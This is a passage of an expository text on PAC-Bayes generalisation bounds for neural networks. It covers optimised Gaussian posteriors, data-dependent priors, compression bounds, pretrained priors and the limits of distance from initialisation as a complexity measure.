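Langford and Caruana's older method changed one weight at a time and recorded how far it could move before the training error rose. This fails in a large network, where a single weight has almost no effect on the error. Dziugaite and Roy instead found the noise by gradient descent on the bound:

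1. Train the network from $w_0$ with SGD for 20 epochs.
2. Centre the posterior at the trained weights and give weight $i$ a noise variance $s_i$, which starts at $|w_i|$. Centre the prior at $w_0$ with a single variance $\lambda$, which starts at $e^{-6}$ (a standard deviation of about 0.05).
3. Draw a noisy copy, compute its training loss and add the square-root term of the bound.
4. Take a gradient step on the posterior's centre, all the $s_i$ and $\lambda$. Repeat steps 3 and 4 200,000 times.
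5. Round $\lambda$ to a preset value, estimate the noisy copies' training error from 150,000 draws, and compute the bound in its tighter kl form.

The KL divergence now takes the general Gaussian form, in which $D^2$ is divided by the prior's variance $\lambda$, so a few sensitive weights no longer determine the penalty for all the others.

The task was a two-class version of MNIST, digits 0–4 against 5–9, with 55,000 training images.

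| Hidden layers | Weights | Test error, SGD network | Test error, noisy copies | KL (nats) | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 600 units | 471,000 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
| 1 of 1,200 | 943,000 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 5,977 | 17.9% |
| 2 of 300 | 326,000 | 1.5% | 3.4% | 5,791 | 17.0% |
| 2 of 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
| 3 of 600 | 1,193,000 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 7,861 | 20.1% |
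| 1 of 600, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 50.3% | 201,131 | vacuous |

The bounds are five to six times the noisy copies' test error, but they vary sensibly with network size and labels. Increasing the network from 326,000 to 2.4 million weights raises the KL by only 48%, while training on random labels multiplies it by 39. Part of the tightness comes from using the kl form, since the square-root form would give a bound of 24.5% for the network in the first row.

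The optimiser adjusted the posterior's centre as well as its noise, and Dziugaite and Roy say this was necessary for bounds this tight. The penalty on $D^2$ pulls the centre towards $w_0$. The SGD weights were still closer to the new centre than any of 10,000 random draws from the posterior. The bound therefore describes a region around the SGD solution, but its $D$ is measured to the new centre and is not exactly the distance that SGD moved the weights.

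Later work improved the training objective. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks*, used the inequality $\mathrm{kl}(a\|b)\ge (b-a)^2/(2b)$ for $a<b$, which gives

$$b\le\left(\sqrt{a+\tfrac B2}+\sqrt{\tfrac B2}\right)^2,\qquad B=\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\log(2\sqrt m/\delta)}{m}.$$

With no training errors and $B = 0.01$, this form limits the error to 2%, compared with 7.1% for the square-root form. This form is tighter whenever the bound is below 25%.

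Still, these methods did not get far beyond MNIST with a prior at the random starting weights. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) reports that the method's error bound with such a prior is 21.7% on ten-class MNIST. When Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues ran the method on CIFAR-10, the bound was 89.9%, almost the 90% error rate of random guessing.

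One much better result is in doubt. *PAC-Bayes with Backprop* reported a bound of 2.3% and a test error of 1.4% on MNIST with a prior at the random initialisation. Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020) could not reproduce this in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds*, even after corresponding with the team that reported it. Their runs with the same architecture averaged a bound of 30.3% and a test error of 11.6%. The later figure of 21.7% is also much closer to their 30.3% bound than to 2.3%.

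### Training the prior's centre

The prior must not depend on the examples used to compute the bound, but it may depend on other examples. One can therefore split the training set, train the prior on one part and compute the bound on the other. In the version in *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021), the kl form stays the same, but the noisy copies' training error and the sample size are computed from the second part only. The posterior can still use all the data.

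Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of the examples goes to the prior, whose centre is then $w_\alpha$. With equal noise, the KL per example becomes

$$\frac{\|w-w_\alpha\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2(1-\alpha)m}.$$

Giving up half the examples is worthwhile only if the distance falls by more than a factor of $\sqrt2$. In the running example, the final weights lie 20 from $w_0$, and they would have to lie within about 1.4 of $w_\alpha$ to reach 0.1 nats per example.

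*Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018) avoids splitting the training set. It allows the prior to depend on the whole set if the procedure for choosing the prior is differentially private, meaning that changing any one example hardly affects the distribution of the procedure's output. Such a prior behaves almost as if it depended only on the data distribution.

Dziugaite and colleagues show that training the prior on data can be necessary even for someone who knows the data distribution exactly. If the prior cannot depend on the sample, the centre that minimises the expected KL is the average of the trained weights over all possible training sets. In their example, a linear classifier learns from 100 noisy inputs with a step size of $1/t$ at step $t$, so the noise in the early inputs has a large and unpredictable effect on the final weights. The expected bound is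 at least 1.1 with the best prior that ignores the sample, but falls to about 0.15 if the prior may depend on the first 24 examples.

Real networks behave similarly. On MNIST, Dziugaite and colleagues ran SGD once on the full data and once on a fraction of it, with the same starting weights and the same order of examples at the beginning. The final weights of the two runs were strongly correlated, and the correlation was stronger for larger fractions. They conclude that most of the variability in SGD arises early in training. A large part of $D$ may therefore come from the path the weights took early in training. The prior can copy that path if some examples are set aside to train it.

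For posteriors centred exactly on the SGD weights, the best error bound on MNIST was about 11%, compared with 46% from an earlier compression method. Training to a lower error loosened the bound, because the extra steps moved the weights in ways the prior did not predict.

Optimising the posterior to minimise the bound gave better results. For a fully connected MNIST network, training the prior on 70% of the data lowered the bound from 30.3% to 3.1% and the test error from 11.6% to 2.2%. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 had an error of about 20% and a bound of about 23%, compared with an error of about 16% for ordinary SGD.

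Learned noise adds little once the prior is trained. Dziugaite and colleagues calculated what the bounds would be if the prior had the ideal variance for every weight. The calculation shows how much could be gained by choosing the variances well, though it doesn't give a valid bound because the ideal variances depend on the data. They tightened the bounds substantially when the prior was centred at $w_0$, but made almost no difference at the best values of $\alpha$.

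### Is this more than a test set?

If half the data go to training the prior, one could use the other half to test the prior's centre instead of computing a PAC-Bayes bound. Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, compared the two options for 14 published results, and the test gave the lower bound in 13.

| Task | PAC-Bayes bound | Test bound for the prior's centre |
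|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers, prior on 50% of the data | 29.0% | 25.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, prior on 50% | 19.5% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, prior on 70% | 16.7% | 15.6% |
| Electricity | 22.3% | 22.9% |

The sample sizes in the CIFAR-10 comparisons imply a training set of 60,000 images, although the actual set has 50,000. The error makes the test bounds slightly too low, but correcting it would not reverse any comparison.

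Lotfi and colleagues raise the same objection to their own best results. A bound with a trained prior covers only the step from prior to posterior. Anything the network learns while the prior is being trained adds nothing to the KL term, and almost all the learning can be moved into that stage. As the KL approaches zero, the bound becomes an ordinary validation bound with a small extra term. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) likewise observes that on harder tasks such as CIFAR-10 the method becomes equivalent to a train-test split with added complexity.

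Dziugaite and colleagues anticipated the comparison and reply that a test bound shows only that a classifier generalises, whereas a PAC-Bayes bound covers a posterior learned from the whole sample and can connect generalisation to the stability of SGD. This is a fair defence of their experiments on posteriors centred at the SGD weights, which measured how predictable SGD is. The defence is weaker for the tightest certificates, because if the prior's centre already has an error of 2%, a small distance from it cannot explain how training reduced the error from 90% to 2%.

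### Counting bits

A compression bound needs neither noise nor distance, because its prior covers a countable list of networks and the KL for a single network $w$ is $\log(1/P(w))$. Lotfi and colleagues use a prior that favours networks with short descriptions. If a compressed file of $\ell$ bits specifies the network, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le \ell\log 2+2\log\ell.$$

To make the file short, they train in a random subspace. The weights are

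$$w = w_0 + A z,$$

where $A$ is a fixed random matrix and $z$ has only $d$ coordinates, far fewer than the number of weights. They round each coordinate to one of $L$ learned values and store the result with arithmetic coding, which uses fewer bits for common values. If the coding needs $H$ bits per coordinate on average, the file length is at most

$$\ell\le\lceil dH\rceil+L\,(16+\lceil\log_2 d\rceil)+2.$$

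With $d = 1{,}000$, $L = 7$ and $H = 2.3$, this is 2,484 bits, or a KL of about 1,740 nats. That is 0.03 nats for each of the 60,000 MNIST training images. The random matrix and $w_0$ add nothing to the KL, because the experimenter fixes them beforehand.

The starting weights still appear in the formula, but distance from them does not determine the bound. Doubling all $L$ values doubles $D$ but leaves the file length unchanged, because each value still takes 16 bits. A network can therefore move far from $w_0$ and have a small KL if a short file describes the movement.

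| Dataset | Prior fixed without data | Prior trained on part of the data |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| FashionMNIST | 32.8% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 93.5% | 40.9% |

The bounds in the left column are more informative because they cover all of the learning, but they are also much looser. The best MNIST network fitted into 0.38 kilobytes, while the one for ImageNet took 46.3 kilobytes.

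The bounds depend on structure in the data. With shuffled CIFAR-10 labels, they were 100% at every subspace dimension, because describing a network that fits random labels takes more information than describing the labels themselves. With shuffled pixels, convolutional networks lost their advantage over fully connected ones. The optimiser made little difference. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the bound was 74.7% with SGD and 75.3% when every step used the full dataset, so gradient noise doesn't seem necessary for finding a compressible solution.

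The guarantee covers only the compressed network, which Lotfi and colleagues trained specifically to be compressible, not a network trained in the usual way. Their bounds also favoured smaller models, although larger ones tend to generalise better.

Zhang and Louis object that tightness isn't enough for an explanation. They found that the KL term of these compression bounds stays flat as the training set grows. This description length therefore cannot account for differences between learning curves, the same weakness they found in $\mu_{\text{orig}}$, although one could argue that a network that has found the right rule should not need a longer description when more examples arrive.

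### Starting from pretrained weights

In fine-tuning, the reference point can be the pretrained network, which is already good and uses up none of the fine-tuning examples, provided that the pretraining data did not include them. Gouk and colleagues (2021) proved a bound that grows with the distance the weights move from their pretrained values, and kept the weights inside a small ball around those values during fine-tuning. Li and Zhang (2021) limited the distance separately in each layer. Ju and colleagues (2022) used the Hessian to account for how sensitive the loss is to each movement.

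Lotfi and colleagues measured how much a pretrained reference tightens PAC-Bayes bounds, both for their own compression method and for the Gaussian method of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, where the KL term depends on distance and noise.

| Dataset (pretraining data) | Gaussian, random start | Gaussian, pretrained | Compression, random start | Compression, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (SVHN) | 21.7% | 16.1% | 11.6% | 9.0% |
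| FashionMNIST (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 30.1% | 32.8% | 28.2% |
| CIFAR-10 (ImageNet) | 89.9% | 54.2% | 58.2% | 35.1% |
| CIFAR-100 (ImageNet) | 100% | 98.1% | 94.6% | 81.3% |

Every bound improved, and the previously useless Gaussian bound on CIFAR-10 became informative. These results are the strongest evidence for distance as a complexity measure. Unlike a prior trained on half of the target dataset, a pretrained prior was trained on a different task. The bound therefore covers everything the network learned about the target task, but it does not explain pretraining.

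Recent work on language models follows the same approach but counts bits of description instead of measuring distance. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies training in which a program checks a model's answers and rewards correct ones. The pretrained checkpoint is fixed, so a description of the trained model only has to contain the update to that checkpoint. For a very large model, even this description is too long, so the method restricts the update to a small number of parameters.

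*Requential Coding* (2026) compresses pretrained language models using self-generated training data. The previous best bounds for compute-optimal models, whose size and amount of data make the best use of a computing budget, came from storing each weight in four bits. That works only for small models trained on unusually large amounts of data. Among models trained on the same two billion tokens, the new bounds improved with model size, as test loss did, whereas earlier compression bounds had favoured small models.

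Another option is to keep the network's weights fixed and optimise only the prompt, which is a far smaller object. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) bounds the error of a prompt optimised in this way. The choice of prior still matters. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a uniform prior over 20-token prompts gives a KL of 230 nats. With 100 examples, the square-root term is then above 1, so the bound is vacuous. The paper therefore uses more informative priors over prompts.

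### Bounds that accept any measure

Viallard and colleagues turned the problem around in 2024 and derived a PAC-Bayes bound into which one can insert any complexity measure. Let $\mu(v)$ be the chosen measure for network $v$. They draw the network from the Gibbs distribution, whose density is

$$Q(v)=\frac{e^{-\mu(v)}}{Z},$$

so networks with a low $\mu$ are more likely. In a disintegrated bound, the complexity term for the network drawn is $\log(Q(v)/P(v))$. Nobody can compute the constant $Z$ for a large network, but a second network $v'$, drawn from the prior, gives a limit on it. The average of $e^{-\mu(v')}/P(v')$ over the prior is $Z$, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds $Z/\delta'$ with probability at most $\delta'$. Otherwise,

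$$\log\frac{Q(v)}{P(v)}\le\mu(v')-\mu(v)+\log\frac{P(v')}{P(v)}+\log\frac1{\delta'}.$$

A useful $\mu$ has to include the training error, because if $\mu$ were only a multiple of $D^2$, $Q$ would be a Gaussian around $w_0$ and would ignore the data. One option is $\beta\hat L(v)+D^2/(2\tau^2)$, where $\beta$ and $\tau$ set the balance between training error and distance. The bound is small only if a moderate $\beta$ is enough to make accurate networks likely under $Q$.

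The theorem would therefore be equally valid if distance were replaced by a norm, a sharpness measure or an arbitrary function of the weights. Its validity is not evidence that networks generalise because they stay near $w_0$.

### What the prior has to contain

A simple argument from distance cannot explain learning at all. Suppose that moving the weights by one unit changes the error, on any data, by at most $K$. A guarantee for $w_0$ with margin $B$ then extends to the trained network:

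$$L(w)\le\hat L(w)+B+2KD.$$

But the same assumption gives $\hat L(w)\ge\hat L(w_0)-KD$, so the right-hand side is at least $\hat L(w_0)+B+KD$. Picard-Weibel and colleagues point out that such a bound is never better than the guarantee for the starting network, which is about 90% error for a random network on ten classes.

PAC-Bayes bounds can be tight because moving the weights away from initialisation can lower the training error faster than it raises the penalty. If the noise added to the weights has the same standard deviation $\sigma$ before and after the move, moving the centre by $D$ can change the average error of the noisy networks by up to $D/(2\sigma)$, by Pinsker's inequality. The penalty for the move is about $D/(2\sigma\sqrt m)$, where $m$ is the number of training examples, which is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt m$.

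Picard-Weibel and colleagues also prove a more general result for bounds that depend on the data only through the posterior's average training error and its divergence from the prior, as most PAC-Bayes bounds do. The best posterior reweights the prior's networks by training error alone, so the smallest possible bound depends only on how much probability the prior gives to each level of training error. Where the networks lie, how flat their surroundings are and how many weights they have matter only through these probabilities.

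A prior with a higher average error can give a tighter bound. With 500 examples, a prior split evenly between a perfect classifier and one that is wrong half the time has an average error of 25% and gives a bound of 6.2%. A prior that puts all its weight on a classifier with 10% error gives a bound of 15.5%.

By one calculation, a certificate of 1.5% on 60,000 examples from one standard bound requires the prior to give a probability of at least $5.3\times10^{-12}$ to networks with a training error below 1.65%. A prior that encodes no relevant knowledge can fall far short of this threshold, even though it looks easy to meet. For example, if a prior already sorted the digits into 20 pure clusters and only the clusters' labels were left to chance, the probability of all the labels being correct would be $10^{-20}$.

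This result clarifies what $D^2/(2\sigma^2)$ measures. Let $G$ be the set of networks that fit the training data well. As in the marginal-likelihood bound, the smallest possible KL for a posterior confined to $G$ is $\log(1/P(G))$. A Gaussian posterior centred on $w$ covers only a small part of $G$, so its KL, $D^2/(2\sigma^2)$, is an upper estimate of that minimum. The estimate may be much too high, since $G$ also contains reordered copies of the same network and many unrelated solutions. A small $D/\sigma$ therefore shows that random initialisation gives good networks enough probability, but this can also be true when $D/\sigma$ is large.

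Picard-Weibel and colleagues doubt that deep learning has a natural prior that meets the requirement without data. The Gaussian bounds from a random start give no reason to disagree for CIFAR-10 and harder tasks, but there is some evidence against this view on MNIST. Dziugaite and Roy's prior contained no information about digits, yet the KL was 5,144 nats for true labels and 201,131 for random ones. The marginal-likelihood bound also separates true labels from random ones. Random networks of these architectures are evidently biased towards functions that resemble the true labelling, and neither $D$ nor the PAC-Bayes theorem explains why.
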